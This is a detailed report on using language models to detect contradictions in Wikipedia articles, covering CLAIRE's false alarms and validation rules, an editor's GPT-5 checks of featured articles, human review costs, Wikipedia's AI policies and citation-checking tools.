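The first kind involves rounding, as with the subway fare of $1.70 or $2. But an instruction to ignore rounding would make models miss some real errors. GPT-5 found that the article on Ulfcytel, an Anglo-Saxon nobleman, gave a distance as "5 miles (10 kilometres)". Five miles is about eight kilometres. A confusing setting in Wikipedia's unit-conversion template had produced the 10. Bayer accepted this as an error and corrected it.

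CLAIRE also flags differences between translated names, such as the Japanese album title "DoriMusu 1" and its English equivalent "Dreams 1", even though both refer to the same album. GPT-5 made a similar mistake when it rejected "Knight Commander's Cross" as the name of the archaeologist Georg Karo's German award in favor of "Grand Cross of Merit with Star". The first is the German government's official English name for the award, and the second is a literal translation.

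Dates cause false alarms when two statements describe different times. This often happens because an atomic fact no longer includes the year, as in the example of Gustavo Capanema's time as education minister. Two dates can also belong to different stages of the same event. Wikipedia's article on redshift dated the start of certain supernova observations to 1988, and GPT-5 proposed changing this to 1998. The results appeared in 1998, but one of the two research teams had begun work in 1988, so the sentence was correct.

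The fourth kind of error is confusing what people believe with what is true. Semnani and colleagues give the example of "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round". Both statements can be true because they describe beliefs, not the shape of the Earth. CLAIRE can also mistake an intention for an action. A plan to open a railway in 1900, for example, does not conflict with its opening in 1903.

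CLAIRE can mistake scholarly disagreement for an error, such as when historians date an event differently or scientists revise a classification. In the article on the ancient siege of Tunis, GPT-5 objected to the date March 237 BC for the siege of the last rebel towns because the Greek historian Polybius gives no month. The article's source was a modern history by Hoyos, who estimated the month. Polybius's omission does not contradict that estimate. But Hoyos marked the date as approximate and the article did not, so an editor could still have improved the sentence.

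In the Palladian architecture case that the editor complained about, CLAIRE treated Georgian style and Palladian influence as mutually exclusive categories, which led to a series of false alarms.

People find some of these cases difficult too. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and had four models judge them. They then reviewed 344 examples in which a model disagreed with the human label and gave reasoning that passed three automated checks. Of these, 117 had wrong labels (6.7% of all 1,749) and another 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). In one type of ambiguous case, a document gives 1000.3 and the statement gives 1000. The true totals are probably higher, because nobody reviewed the examples on which all four models agreed with the label.

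Other false alarms occur because software misreads the page. Bayer attributes four of his 13 rejections to such errors by OpenAI's software, and suspects the same of a fifth. In one case, GPT-5 reported that the article on the African striped weasel left out the meanings of two Latin words. The meanings were on the page, inside a template that the software had apparently dropped.

### An error in the instructions

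CLAIRE's prompt may cause some of its false alarms over translated names. One of the verifier's five worked examples is about a song that won a Korean music award in 2010. The title is "Song is Universal" in the claim and "Universal Song" in the document. According to the example, these are likely the same song, yet the suggested score is around 0.8.

This conflicts with the error analysis, where Semnani and colleagues treat such variants as acceptable. CLAIRE's cutoff in the test was 0.5, so a verifier that applied the example to "DoriMusu 1" and "Dreams 1" would flag a contradiction. Semnani and colleagues attribute such false alarms to limited understanding of context, but the model may be following a bad example. A more capable model might not do better, because following the prompt more closely would lead to the same result.

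The prompt also refers the model to its examples on "translations, time-related issues, ordering", but none of the five examples covers time or rounding, two of the most obvious sources of false alarms.

Nobody seems to have measured how much the song example matters. One could test this by changing its suggested score to 0 and running CLAIRE again on facts that involve translated names. There is some evidence that examples affect results. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to their prompt, 11 of 12 models did better. They suspect that a general instruction cannot easily cover all the edge cases in fact verification. If good examples help with edge cases, an example with the wrong score could plausibly do harm.

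WikiCollide's annotators had their own guidelines for difficult cases. If those guidelines differ from CLAIRE's prompt, CLAIRE can be marked wrong for following it. Comparing the guidelines with the prompt line by line would take little effort and could find such conflicts before anyone changes the model or the search.

A more expensive remedy is to make the verifier argue that the context does not resolve the conflict, as in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. This and the other required arguments raised the total search cost from $47 to $56 but lowered the cost per valid finding from about $16 to $11. The comparison is rough because it rests on three valid findings without the arguments and five with them.

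### Abstaining when the evidence is there

A system can also find too few conflicts. Pavlíček and colleagues studied this with their small collections, where a single search retrieved the annotated evidence for almost every claim. The system was still wrong on 78 of 293 claims. Of these 78 claims, 62 had annotated evidence, and the verifier had received all of it for 56 of those 62.

The most common error was a verdict of "not enough information" on a claim that the annotators had labelled as supported or refuted. This happened 34 times, and in 33 cases the evidence packet was complete. The verifier gave this verdict for 15 of the 33 claims. For the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which the software replaced with "not enough information". Ten of those 18 original verdicts were right.

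Some of the verifier's 15 abstentions are defensible. One claim was that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film. The evidence described it as science fiction, which the annotators considered a refutation, but the verifier abstained. A film can be both, so the abstention seems more accurate than the label. It also fits FEVER's own advice that being Colombian does not rule out being Canadian. CLAIRE did the opposite with Palladian buildings, where it wrongly assumed that two categories exclude each other.

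Four other abstentions were on claims from satirical or fabricated sources. The annotators treated the origin as a refutation, but the verifier abstained on the grounds that the passages didn't cover the event itself. In another four, the verifier failed to take a further step, such as dividing one number by another to check a percentage. This is a more serious weakness for finding contradictions, since the case of Lúcio Costa's age, for example, depends on a simple subtraction.

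The language model Claude proposed these finer categories, and no independent annotators checked them. The split between 15 and 18 is more reliable, because Pavlíček and colleagues calculated it from the saved replies.

### The Labor Day case and the validation rules

The remaining 18 abstentions came from validation rules, which the software applies after the verifier has answered. The verifier's reply contains a verdict and a written justification. It also says whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, with a confidence level, and estimates how much of the claim the evidence covers. Four rules check these parts against each other:

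- *Stance alignment.* A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the verifier marked the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- *Coverage.* A verdict of "supported" also needs the verifier to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- *Conflict declaration.* If the verifier marked passages on both sides, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence". That verdict in turn requires passages on both sides.
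- *Attribution review.* If the claim contains an expression such as "said", "declared" or "according to", a second model call checks whether the passages establish who made the statement, what it was and when.

If a verdict fails a rule, the software replaces it with "not enough information". It never changes "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse.

For example, one FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The verifier marked the passage as refuting the claim and concluded the same in its justification, but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage was marked as supporting the claim, the stance rule changed the final answer to "not enough information".

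The rule detected a real inconsistency, but it could only trigger an abstention. The same thing happened with four other claims. In all five, the justification and marked passages pointed to "refuted", the correct label, but the verdict field contained "supported". "Incapable of" may have contributed to the Labor Day error, but only two of the five claims contain a negation.

Taking the verdict from the marked passages would have corrected all five answers, but it would not always work. Pavlíček and colleagues tested ten verifiers and found 27 replies with this kind of contradiction. The marked passages gave the correct label in 19 of them.

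When a model's explanation and verdict disagree, either can be wrong. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to judge a grader's assessment of a draft. In one case, GPT-5-mini correctly rejected the grader's claim in its explanation but accepted it in its verdict. In another, the explanation was wrong and the verdict was right. An automatic repair that always changed the verdict to match the explanation would have corrected the first verdict and made the second wrong.

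Another weakness of all four rules is that they rely on what a model writes about its own verdict or the evidence. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a similar idea on a different task, labelling the sentiment a text expresses towards a person or organisation. Using the model's explanation and the other fields of its reply to check its label did not reliably improve the results.

The table shows what the rules did to the single-pass system's verdicts on the 293 claims.

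| Rule | Verdicts replaced | Right verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict declaration | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Attribution review caused most of these errors. The software used a list of words to decide which claims needed the review, and one of them was "states". This triggered a review of the claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states", where the word is a noun. The word "declared" triggered a review of the claim that officials had declared the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County by 11 March 2020. The verifier had correctly refuted this claim with a passage that reported no confirmed cases on that date, but the review blocked the verdict.

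A better word list would have saved only these two of the seven lost verdicts. The other five claims really were about what someone had said, and their verdicts were lost because the reviewer required an explicit denial to refute such a claim. Evidence that a quotation came from a satirical website was not enough.

Nine of the ten lost verdicts were on AVeriTeC, where the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. The other was on the Wikipedia claims, where the number of correct verdicts rose from 80 to 81 on FEVER and stayed at 69 on FEVER 2.0.

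### Ten verifiers with the same evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues also gave ten models identical evidence packets for all 293 claims, to test whether these problems were specific to one small model. This test used an earlier version of the system without attribution review. The other three rules replaced 114 verdicts. They removed 57 correct verdicts, corrected 22 wrong ones and did not change whether the other 35 were correct.

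The abstentions in the table are only for the 215 claims that the annotators labelled as supported or refuted, while the effect of the rules is measured on all 293 claims.

| Verifier | Abstentions by the verifier | Abstentions from the rules | Change in correct verdicts due to the rules | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7 | 10 | +4 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 | 10 | −4 | 0 |
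| Qwen 3.5 122B | 20 | 8 | −3 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43 | 7 | −6 | 2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 35 | 9 | −7 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 79 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 55 | 5 | +3 | 0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 39 | 4 | −2 | 13 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 21 | −15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 32 | 8 | −5 | 22 |

For seven of the ten models, the rules removed more right verdicts than they added. The worst result, for Muse Glimmer, came mostly from the coverage rule. That model often labelled a claim "supported" but rated the evidence as covering too little of it, and the rule replaced 15 of its verdicts. Even without Muse Glimmer, the rules removed 40 right verdicts and corrected only 20 wrong ones.

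The same rule can therefore be useful with one model and harmful with another, depending on how reliably the model fills in the fields that the rule checks. A developer who switches to a newer model would need to test the rules again.

For nine of the ten models, the verifier itself made most of the abstentions. Larger models did not abstain less often, and the smallest Qwen model abstained least. On 26 claims, at least seven of the ten models abstained or had their verdict replaced. Some of these abstentions may be correct, because the researchers did not check whether each packet in this test contained all the annotated evidence.

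Pavlíček and colleagues do not conclude that developers should remove validation. They argue that a fact-checker has to do more than match a dataset's labels, and that a verdict without a supporting passage is little use to readers, even when it is right. They regard the fault with "states" as a defect to repair, and recommend measuring the rules' error rate as one would for any other component.

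This defence is strong for a tool that reports contradictions, since an editor cannot act on a report without the conflicting passage. But it does not justify discarding the Labor Day reply, which contained the right passage. A tool with human reviewers could mark such a reply as contradictory and send it to them with the passage.

### Operational failures

Some investigations produce no usable verdict, for example because the verifier's reply has the wrong format or the controller doesn't finish within its limits. Pavlíček and colleagues call these operational failures. In their main tests with the small collections, 262 of 4,688 runs failed this way. Of these, 154 involved the dependency controller and 98 involved malformed replies from the verifier.

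The model can also reach its output limit before it settles on a verdict. This happened in 38 of the single-pass system's replies in the later test on 714 Wikipedia claims. Each of these replies began with a provisional verdict, and 14 of those verdicts were right.

Pavlíček and colleagues count a failure as a wrong answer, not as an abstention. Unlike a failure, an abstention is a conclusion about the evidence. One third of the 714 claims are labelled "not enough information", so if they had recorded every failure as an abstention, perhaps a third of the failures would have counted as correct answers, which could have raised a system's score.

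In a search for contradictions, the corresponding mistake would be to record a failed run as a score of 0. The fact would then appear consistent although nobody had checked it. The software should list such facts separately and rerun their checks.

### Locating an error

Since a wrong verdict can start at several points, developers need to save the intermediate results of each investigation. Once they have ruled out an operational failure, they can trace the missing or misused evidence in order. For Lúcio Costa's age, the checks would be:

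1. *Store.* Does the collection contain his date of birth? If not, no search can find it.
2. *Candidates.* Did any search return that passage? If not, the queries or the ranking need work.
3. *Packet.* Did the passage reach the verifier, or did the system leave it out?
4. *Verdict.* Did the verifier use the date to calculate his age and recognise the conflict?
5. *Validation.* Did a later rule overturn the verdict?

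Pavlíček and colleagues applied this kind of check to the single-pass system's errors on claims with annotated evidence.

| First problem found | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence not among the candidates | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence left out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
| Operational failure | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong final verdict with complete evidence | 56 | 20 |
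| Total | 62 | 90 |

Better search could have fixed almost none of the errors with the small collections, but most errors with the full collections occurred when the evidence was incomplete. All 37 cases where evidence was missing from the store were on AVeriTeC, where the archives lacked some of the web pages that annotators had cited. The last row combines the fourth and fifth checks. Separating them requires both the final verdict and the verdict before the rules were applied.

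The two columns are not fully comparable, because "complete evidence" in AVeriTeC's full collections means only that the verifier received some passage from every cited page. Missing evidence also does not always cause an error. The single-pass system judged 23 of 60 AVeriTeC claims correctly even though the archive lacked at least one cited page.

Semnani and colleagues do not say how many of the contradictions that CLAIRE missed in WikiCollide were due to the search and how many to the verifier. Researchers could run the same check on these misses, since the dataset includes the conflicting passages. The check would probably understate the search failures, because annotators worked mainly from passages that CLAIRE had already found. It would still identify any cases where the verifier received a conflicting passage but gave it a low score, which more searching would not have fixed.

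## Human review of reported findings

CLAIRE gives people a score and some evidence, and they have to do the rest. That work consists of three different jobs:

- *Labelling.* A person decides whether the evidence contradicts a fact, and researchers use the answers to test systems.
- *Confirming.* A person decides whether a conflict that the system has reported is real.
- *Correcting.* An editor works out which passage is wrong, usually from sources outside Wikipedia, and changes it.

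A reviewer can confirm that an article contains an error without knowing how to correct it. A comment under Bayer's article on featured articles describes one such case. An editor asked Google's Gemini for errors in the article on SMS *Pommern*, a German warship, and Gemini reported that the infobox gave 20 light guns while the text gave 22. The editor confirmed this and found in the page history that both places had 20 until 2022, when the article's main author raised the number in the text and forgot to update the infobox. The editor still didn't know which number was right, and couldn't find out by comparing the infobox with the text.

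Someone who only confirms reports also can't tell how much the system missed, because nobody checks the claims it did not flag.

### Whether feedback reaches the agent

Semnani and colleagues describe no step that returns a person's answer to the controller, and their automated tests had no reviewer. The controller's prompt nevertheless includes the statement that when it reports a conflict, "a human will review it and provide feedback", which suggests that the agent carries on after the reviewer answers.

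Letting reviewers reply during an investigation looks fairly simple, because their answers could go into the controller's record of earlier actions. In the Jonathan Browning case, a reviewer could reply that the man born in 1805 is the father, and the controller could spend its remaining steps looking for the son. The software would have to save the investigation and resume it later, since a volunteer may take days to answer.

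Feedback on one claim could also help with others. With the Palladian buildings, one rejection with a reason attached could have removed the rest of the flags. But a mistaken rejection would hide real contradictions in the same way, so other editors would need to be able to find and reverse it.

Even without feedback, the sentence in the prompt may affect the results. A model might report more findings if a person will catch its mistakes, or fewer if a person will judge them. Nobody seems to have tried removing the sentence.

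### What reviewers see

Semnani and colleagues built two interfaces, a web tool for labelling WikiCollide and a browser extension for finding contradictions while reading or editing Wikipedia.

In the labelling tool, an annotator first checks that the extracted fact matches its source paragraph. The next screens show the documents CLAIRE retrieved, its clarifications, the trace of its actions, and GPT-4o's arguments for both sides. The annotator then chooses "consistent" or "inconsistent" and writes a justification that cites the evidence.

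The extension adds a button to Wikipedia pages. When someone clicks it, GPT-4o splits the article into atomic facts and CLAIRE checks them in the background. The extension highlights each claim that may be inconsistent and opens a side panel with an explanation, links to the conflicting articles, and buttons to accept or reject the finding.

| | Labelling tool | Browser extension |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The researchers and 17 paid annotators | Wikipedia editors and readers |
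| Facts shown | Every fact selected for the dataset | Only claims that CLAIRE flags |
| Arguments | One for each side | An explanation of the inconsistency |
| Evidence | Retrieved documents, clarifications and the trace | Links to the conflicting articles |
| Answer | A label with a written justification | Accept or reject |

The extension is faster to use, but it shows only the argument for a contradiction. An editor using only the extension to check the claim about Half Dome's height would have to think of the rounding argument on their own. Adding the opposing argument would take about one more model call per flag, which is little compared with the time a person spends reviewing the flag.

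The justifications in the labelling tool make individual labels easy to check, but the labels are harder to judge as a group because Semnani and colleagues don't report how often two people gave the same fact the same label.

The extension's availability is another limit. When Bayer reviewed the research in late 2025, the project did not seem to have released it.

### The study of eight editors

Semnani and colleagues tested the extension with eight experienced Wikipedia editors, recruited through a notice on Meta-Wiki, a site where the Wikipedia community coordinates its work. All had been active for over a year and had made at least 200 edits, with a median of about 2,100.

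Each editor spent 30 minutes on each of two articles and listed every inconsistency they found. For one article they could use the extension but no outside search, and for the other they could use search engines, chatbots and anything else except the extension. The researchers randomised the order of the two tasks.

The editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the extension. Seven of the eight said it made them more confident in identifying inconsistencies.

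The editors without the extension could use any other tool, including search engines and chatbots, which makes the comparison fairer than one against reading alone. But there are several reasons to doubt that the extension would help this much in ordinary use.

The articles came from a pool of ten, each of which the researchers had already found to contain several inconsistencies. An editor who checks an ordinary article may find only one or none, and will spend a larger share of the time on false alarms. The researchers do not say whether they used CLAIRE to find the ten articles. If they did, the test would also favour contradictions that CLAIRE can detect.

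The numbers are also small. Semnani and colleagues give no counts, but if 64.7% compares two totals, the smallest totals that fit are 17 and 28, or about two inconsistencies per editor without the extension and three and a half with it. The true totals could be a multiple of these. Either way, one unusually easy article or unusually fast editor could change the percentage considerably, and the paper gives no margin of error.

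It is also unclear whether anyone checked the editors' lists. If nobody did, an editor who accepted every highlighted claim would have seemed to do very well. The result would then measure both how many flags editors accept and how many contradictions they find.

The confidence figure has the same weakness. People may feel more confident because the extension helps them judge correctly, or because a clear explanation makes a wrong flag sound right. Semnani and colleagues did not compare each editor's confidence with their accuracy. Seven of the eight people answered positively, but with so small a sample, the share among all editors could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

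The written comments are more informative. One editor was impressed to get 126 inconsistencies within a few minutes. Another found one very clear inconsistency and could confirm it quickly using the explanation and links. Others thought the extension would help people who don't know the subject, although those people are the least able to recognise a false alarm.

The main complaints included false alarms, speed and the design of the interface. "I didn't like how often the tool was wrong," one editor wrote. The same editor accepted that highlighting uncertain claims might be better in theory, but every mistake annoyed them. Volunteers can turn the extension off, so a cutoff chosen to find the most contradictions may find fewer in practice if its false alarms drive people away.

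### One editor and 31 featured articles

Bayer's experiment with GPT-5 included both confirming reported errors and correcting them, and he published almost every step. He got the idea from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who had written that GPT-5 found at least one error in almost every Wikipedia page he checked. Bayer began on 5 October 2025 and used Brown's exact prompt.

He corrected 35 of the 38 errors that he confirmed. The other three were harder to fix:

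- The article on a television episode dated an Art Directors Guild award to 2023, although the Guild calls it a 2024 award. Wikipedia has long dated these awards by the year of the work, so a change would affect many articles and need a wider discussion.
- The article on redshift listed several astronomical records that were out of date. Updating them meant sorting out different categories of record, and Bayer was not sure that GPT-5 had all the new ones right.
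- A link to the "original text" of a law of 1460 led to a version from a chronicle. Bayer did not immediately find the original online.

Some flags took a lot of work without leading to an answer. The article on the red-billed quelea, an African bird, dated its introduction to the island of Réunion to 2000. GPT-5 proposed 2002, but Bayer found French sources that mentioned a colony in 2001. He also found in the page history that someone had originally written "in 2000-s", which another editor took for a typing error and changed to "in 2000". GPT-5's date was wrong and Wikipedia's may have been too, so he marked the case as inconclusive.

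In another inconclusive case, the cited source was probably wrong. The article on the actor Chris Pratt said that *People* magazine ranked him second on its 2014 list of the sexiest men alive. The cited HuffPost article supports this, but *People* apparently did not number its list, so the statement may be false even though it matches its source.

Besides the software failures and misreadings described earlier, several of the 13 rejected reports came from careless use of sources. GPT-5 claimed that an article about the game *The Witcher 3* could not support a sales figure for *Terraria*, another game, but the article mentions that figure in passing. For an archaeological site in Gaza, GPT-5 measured the distance to the sea from the wrong point on the coast. It also objected to three scientific plant names that the Wikipedia article had copied correctly from its source. Bayer thought the more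 common spellings would be better but did not count the old ones as errors.

The confirmed errors often had simple causes, and some had survived for a long time. In an article on a snooker tournament, a copyeditor had apparently misread "foul shots" as "four" and changed the text to "four snookers". The infobox on the Confederate politician John Bullock Clark had a wrong date for almost 13 years, while the text of the same article gave the right one. CLAIRE is not designed to catch contradictions within an article, since it searches only other articles.

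### What other editors objected to

Much of the discussion under Bayer's article was about its headline, "AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles". Several editors called it misleading because he had tested only 31 of more than 6,800 articles. Bayer replied, correctly, that a sample's size does not determine whether it is representative. Another editor pointed out that his sample was not random because it came from the main page. The main-page schedule favours variety, and the 31 articles had on average earned featured status more recently than most. Even if the sample had been random, finding errors in 28 of 31 articles would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 75% to 97% for the share of featured articles with errors.

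The editor Wehwalt questioned one of the corrections. The article on the British fourpence coin stated that the fourpence and the threepence, which had the same diameter, "could not co-exist". GPT-5 flagged this on the grounds that both had circulated for about ten years. Bayer called the objection a bit nitpicky but accepted it, and rewrote the sentence to say that the similarity "may have been" a reason for ending the fourpence. Wehwalt thought the original was acceptable and pointed out that the source contains no such doubt. He checked the source and changed the sentence again. He thought the experiment had added an error to an article that had none.

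Hog Farm, another editor, raised the broader problem of printed sources. GPT-5 had claimed that Clark served only in the second session of a Confederate congress, but a printed history says he attended the first. Bayer had rejected the claim too. Hog Farm saw strong potential in using such tools to check articles for internal contradictions, but called them useless for anything that requires reading a book. In Hog Farm's field, the best sources are often in print, and websites sometimes copy errors from Wikipedia.

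This objection applies fully to the editor who has to decide which side is right, but less to CLAIRE, which does not make that decision. If the wrong article agrees with several websites and the accurate one agrees with a book, a quick web search may lead the editor to change the accurate one.

The experiment also depended on one reviewer. Bayer often spent a lot of time learning about a topic first, so his confirmations are probably better than most people's would be. But nobody else judged all 56 reports independently, and the fourpence case shows that experienced editors can disagree.

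### How long review takes

Semnani and colleagues do not estimate the reviewers' workload, but their figures allow a rough calculation. At the WikiCollide annotators' average of 6.5 minutes per fact, reviewing the 44 flags from the random sample would take about 4.8 hours. Since 23 of the flags were real contradictions, reviewers would spend about 12 minutes for each one they found.

An article with 100 facts would produce about six flags, which would take 41 minutes to review. The editor who got 126 flags in a few minutes would need almost 14 hours to review them properly. For all 2.4 billion facts in English Wikipedia, CLAIRE would produce about 150 million flags, and reviewing them would take 8,000 people a year of full-time work.

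The estimate depends heavily on the share of flags that are right and on the time each one takes:

| Assumption | Share of flags that are right | Minutes per confirmed contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Random facts, 6.5 minutes per flag | 52% | 12 |
| Random facts, 30 minutes per flag | 52% | 57 |
| WikiCollide's error rates applied to ordinary facts, 6.5 minutes per flag | 6.5% | 100 |

The 30-minute figure is about how long Hou and colleagues needed to check an editor's warning about a contradiction. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because WikiCollide's consistent facts are unusually confusing.

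The 6.5-minute figure could be too high for an experienced editor, because annotators also had to check the extraction and write a justification, and the facts were harder than average. It could also be too low, because it covers only deciding whether a conflict exists. An editor still has to find the right value, correct the article and discuss the change with other editors. Bayer's experience with the quelea suggests that these steps can take longer than confirming the conflict, but nobody has published timings for them.

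### Whether reviewers trust the system too much

A reviewer who has accepted several good flags may start accepting the next ones without reading the evidence. Wikipedia's information page on large language models warns of a user who makes a spot check, sees no problem and is then inclined to accept everything else. The warning is plausible, but the page cites no research for it. Neither Semnani and colleagues nor Bayer measured how often a reviewer accepts a false report.

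There is some indirect evidence that reviewers don't simply agree with the system. They rejected about two thirds of GPT-4o mini's flags in WikiCollide and almost half of CLAIRE's in the random sample. A high rejection rate does not prove that they rejected the right flags, however.

The annotators also worked under better conditions than most editors would. They had passed a test, earned at least $16 an hour, saw arguments for both sides and had to justify each answer in writing. A volunteer using the extension gets only one explanation and two buttons, so we can't safely assume that they will be as careful.

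Too much trust can also cause people to miss errors. If an article has no highlighted claims, a reader may assume it has no contradictions and stop looking. Even in the test half of WikiCollide, CLAIRE missed about one contradiction in seven. A message such as "no conflict found in the articles searched" would be more accurate than an unmarked page.

Researchers could measure over-reliance fairly easily by mixing facts that CLAIRE is known to have flagged wrongly with real contradictions, showing them to editors through the extension and counting how many of the wrong flags the editors accept. They could also show half the editors an argument for each side to test whether that helps.

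One remedy is to ask reviewers for evidence as well as a click. Wiki Education, which supports students and others who write for Wikipedia, does this with text that may come from a chatbot. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains that staff treat a flag from an AI detector only as a reason to look closer. They ask the person who added the text to confirm each claim and quote the paragraph of the source that supports it. The extension could similarly ask a reviewer to select the two conflicting sentences before accepting a report. This would slow reviewers down, but they would at least have to open both articles.

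### What Wikipedia's rules allow

English Wikipedia lets editors use a language model to look for contradictions, but not to write the corrected text. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* dates the editors' decision to 20 March 2026, and IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the ban as in force that October.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using the models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may translate articles from other language editions under separate rules, and they may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. Within a week, the wording of the second exception had become narrower, and the version quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026)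 allows only "basic copyedits".

The information page covers error detection, which the guideline does not mention. According to the page's June 2026 version, the ban does not cover indirect uses, such as finding an infobox that does not match the article's prose. On this reading, the *Pommern* check would be allowed. However, the page only explains Wikipedia's norms and is not itself a policy or guideline, so it carries less weight than the ban.

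An editor could therefore run CLAIRE, confirm a conflict, look up the sources and write the correction. Other steps would be riskier:

- *Automatic edits.* The information page rules out using language models for "unapproved bot-like editing". A program that corrected articles on its own would fall under this, and would also break the ban if a model wrote the new text.
- *Talk-page reports.* Editors may strike out or hide comments that a model has obviously written. Someone who wants to report a conflict should describe it in their own words and link to both articles instead of pasting CLAIRE's explanation.
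- *Mass corrections.* The page also warns against using models for high-speed editing of articles, because nobody can check that many changes properly. This would be a temptation for anyone with a list of 126 flags.

German Wikipedia more explicitly allows AI-assisted error detection. This is one of the exceptions to a ban on AI-generated articles that its editors adopted in February 2026 with a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

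Many editors remain wary of AI. 404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI* reported that when Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales used ChatGPT to review a draft article and suggested that it could be helpful, editors replied that its answer was full of mistakes. Wales does not want AI to edit articles directly. Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, quotes him as saying that newer models invent less but that the problem is still "very, very bad". Editors are much more likely to accept a tool that leaves every decision to them.

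### Tools that check citations

Once an editor has confirmed a contradiction, the next step is usually to check what each article's source says. Several tools use language models for this, comparing a claim with the page it cites, whereas CLAIRE compares it with other articles.

A citation to a real publication can still fail this check. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* whose AI-written passages cited real German and French publications that were off topic. The French one was about a different organism. The news report also quotes Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of a group of volunteers who clean up AI-generated text, as saying that another volunteer's AI tool for checking sources still makes mistakes.

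AI Source Verification is a script by the volunteer Alaexis that runs on Wikipedia pages. It takes the text between a citation and the previous one, fetches the cited web page and uses a language model to check whether the page supports the text. Editors can use a free open model or a commercial one.

Alaexis tested several models and summarised the results in *Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker for Wikipedia's software. Claude did best, with a specificity of about 70% and less than 15% false positives. These figures are hard to interpret because specificity and the false-positive rate normally add up to 100%, so the two percentages must refer to different totals. The open models were only slightly worse, which suggests that a volunteer tool does not need the most expensive model.

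The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, has been exploring a similar check. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks* describes a prototype by a researcher who posts as Isaac. The prototype extracts a claim and the address of its source, downloads the source, and uses a language model to judge whether it supports the claim.

Isaac tried the process on 300 edits from December 2025 that seemed to add a citation. Eight of the revisions no longer existed. For another 41, the software could not pair a claim with a web address, in about half of these cases because the cited source, such as a book, didn't have one. That left 251 pairs. The software could download the source for 192 of them, but some downloads contained only a paywall or an abstract. In total, almost half of the citations were already impossible to check before the model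 judged anything.

When two articles contradict each other, the tool may therefore be able to read the source for only one of them. For example, it can check the dictionary of the French nobility cited in the Châtellerault article only if the text is online. A "supported" verdict for one article would then leave the other unchecked, so the editor should not use it to decide between them.

Isaac also judged 51 of the citations by hand. About 30% fully supported the claim, 25% supported part of it and 25% did not support it. The rest were in other languages or no longer readable. All of these citations came from people with fewer than ten edits, so the unsupported share is probably much lower across Wikipedia.

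Partial support is common because a typical sentence makes several claims. The first 50 sentences averaged 4.5 claims each, almost the same as Min and colleagues counted in ChatGPT's biographies. One sentence said that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it joined A&M Records in 1989. A source might confirm everything except the year. Many editors would accept that source anyway, but a model that checks each claim separately might report a problem.

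Isaac saw this strictness in a small test of gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 37 citations. The model did well on unsupported claims but rejected some supported ones. It rejected one apparently because the source didn't confirm that the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American. In two other cases, the publication date was missing from the downloaded text, so the model made wrong assumptions about when things had happened. Supplying the date should fix those two errors.

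The Foundation had not decided who should receive the results. The software could warn new editors as they add a citation, or help experienced editors choose which recent changes to review. Alaexis was cautious about showing warnings to newcomers because false alarms could discourage them. In December 2025, people made 78,460 edits that added a citation through Wikipedia's visual editor alone. If half of these are checkable, the system would assess about one edit every minute, whoever receives the results.

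AI Source Verification had 14 active users in early 2026. Isaac suggested letting them record whether each verdict was right, which would have provided more data for testing. Alaexis considered this impractical because by the time people have investigated a citation, they have left the page that shows the verdict. CLAIRE's accept and reject buttons could have the same problem, since checking a report properly means opening other articles.

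Alaexis proposed watching for edits instead. If someone changes a citation after the tool flags it, the flag was probably right. But people have no reason to edit when they find that a flag was wrong or when they ignore it, so this method could not tell false alarms from flags that nobody checked.
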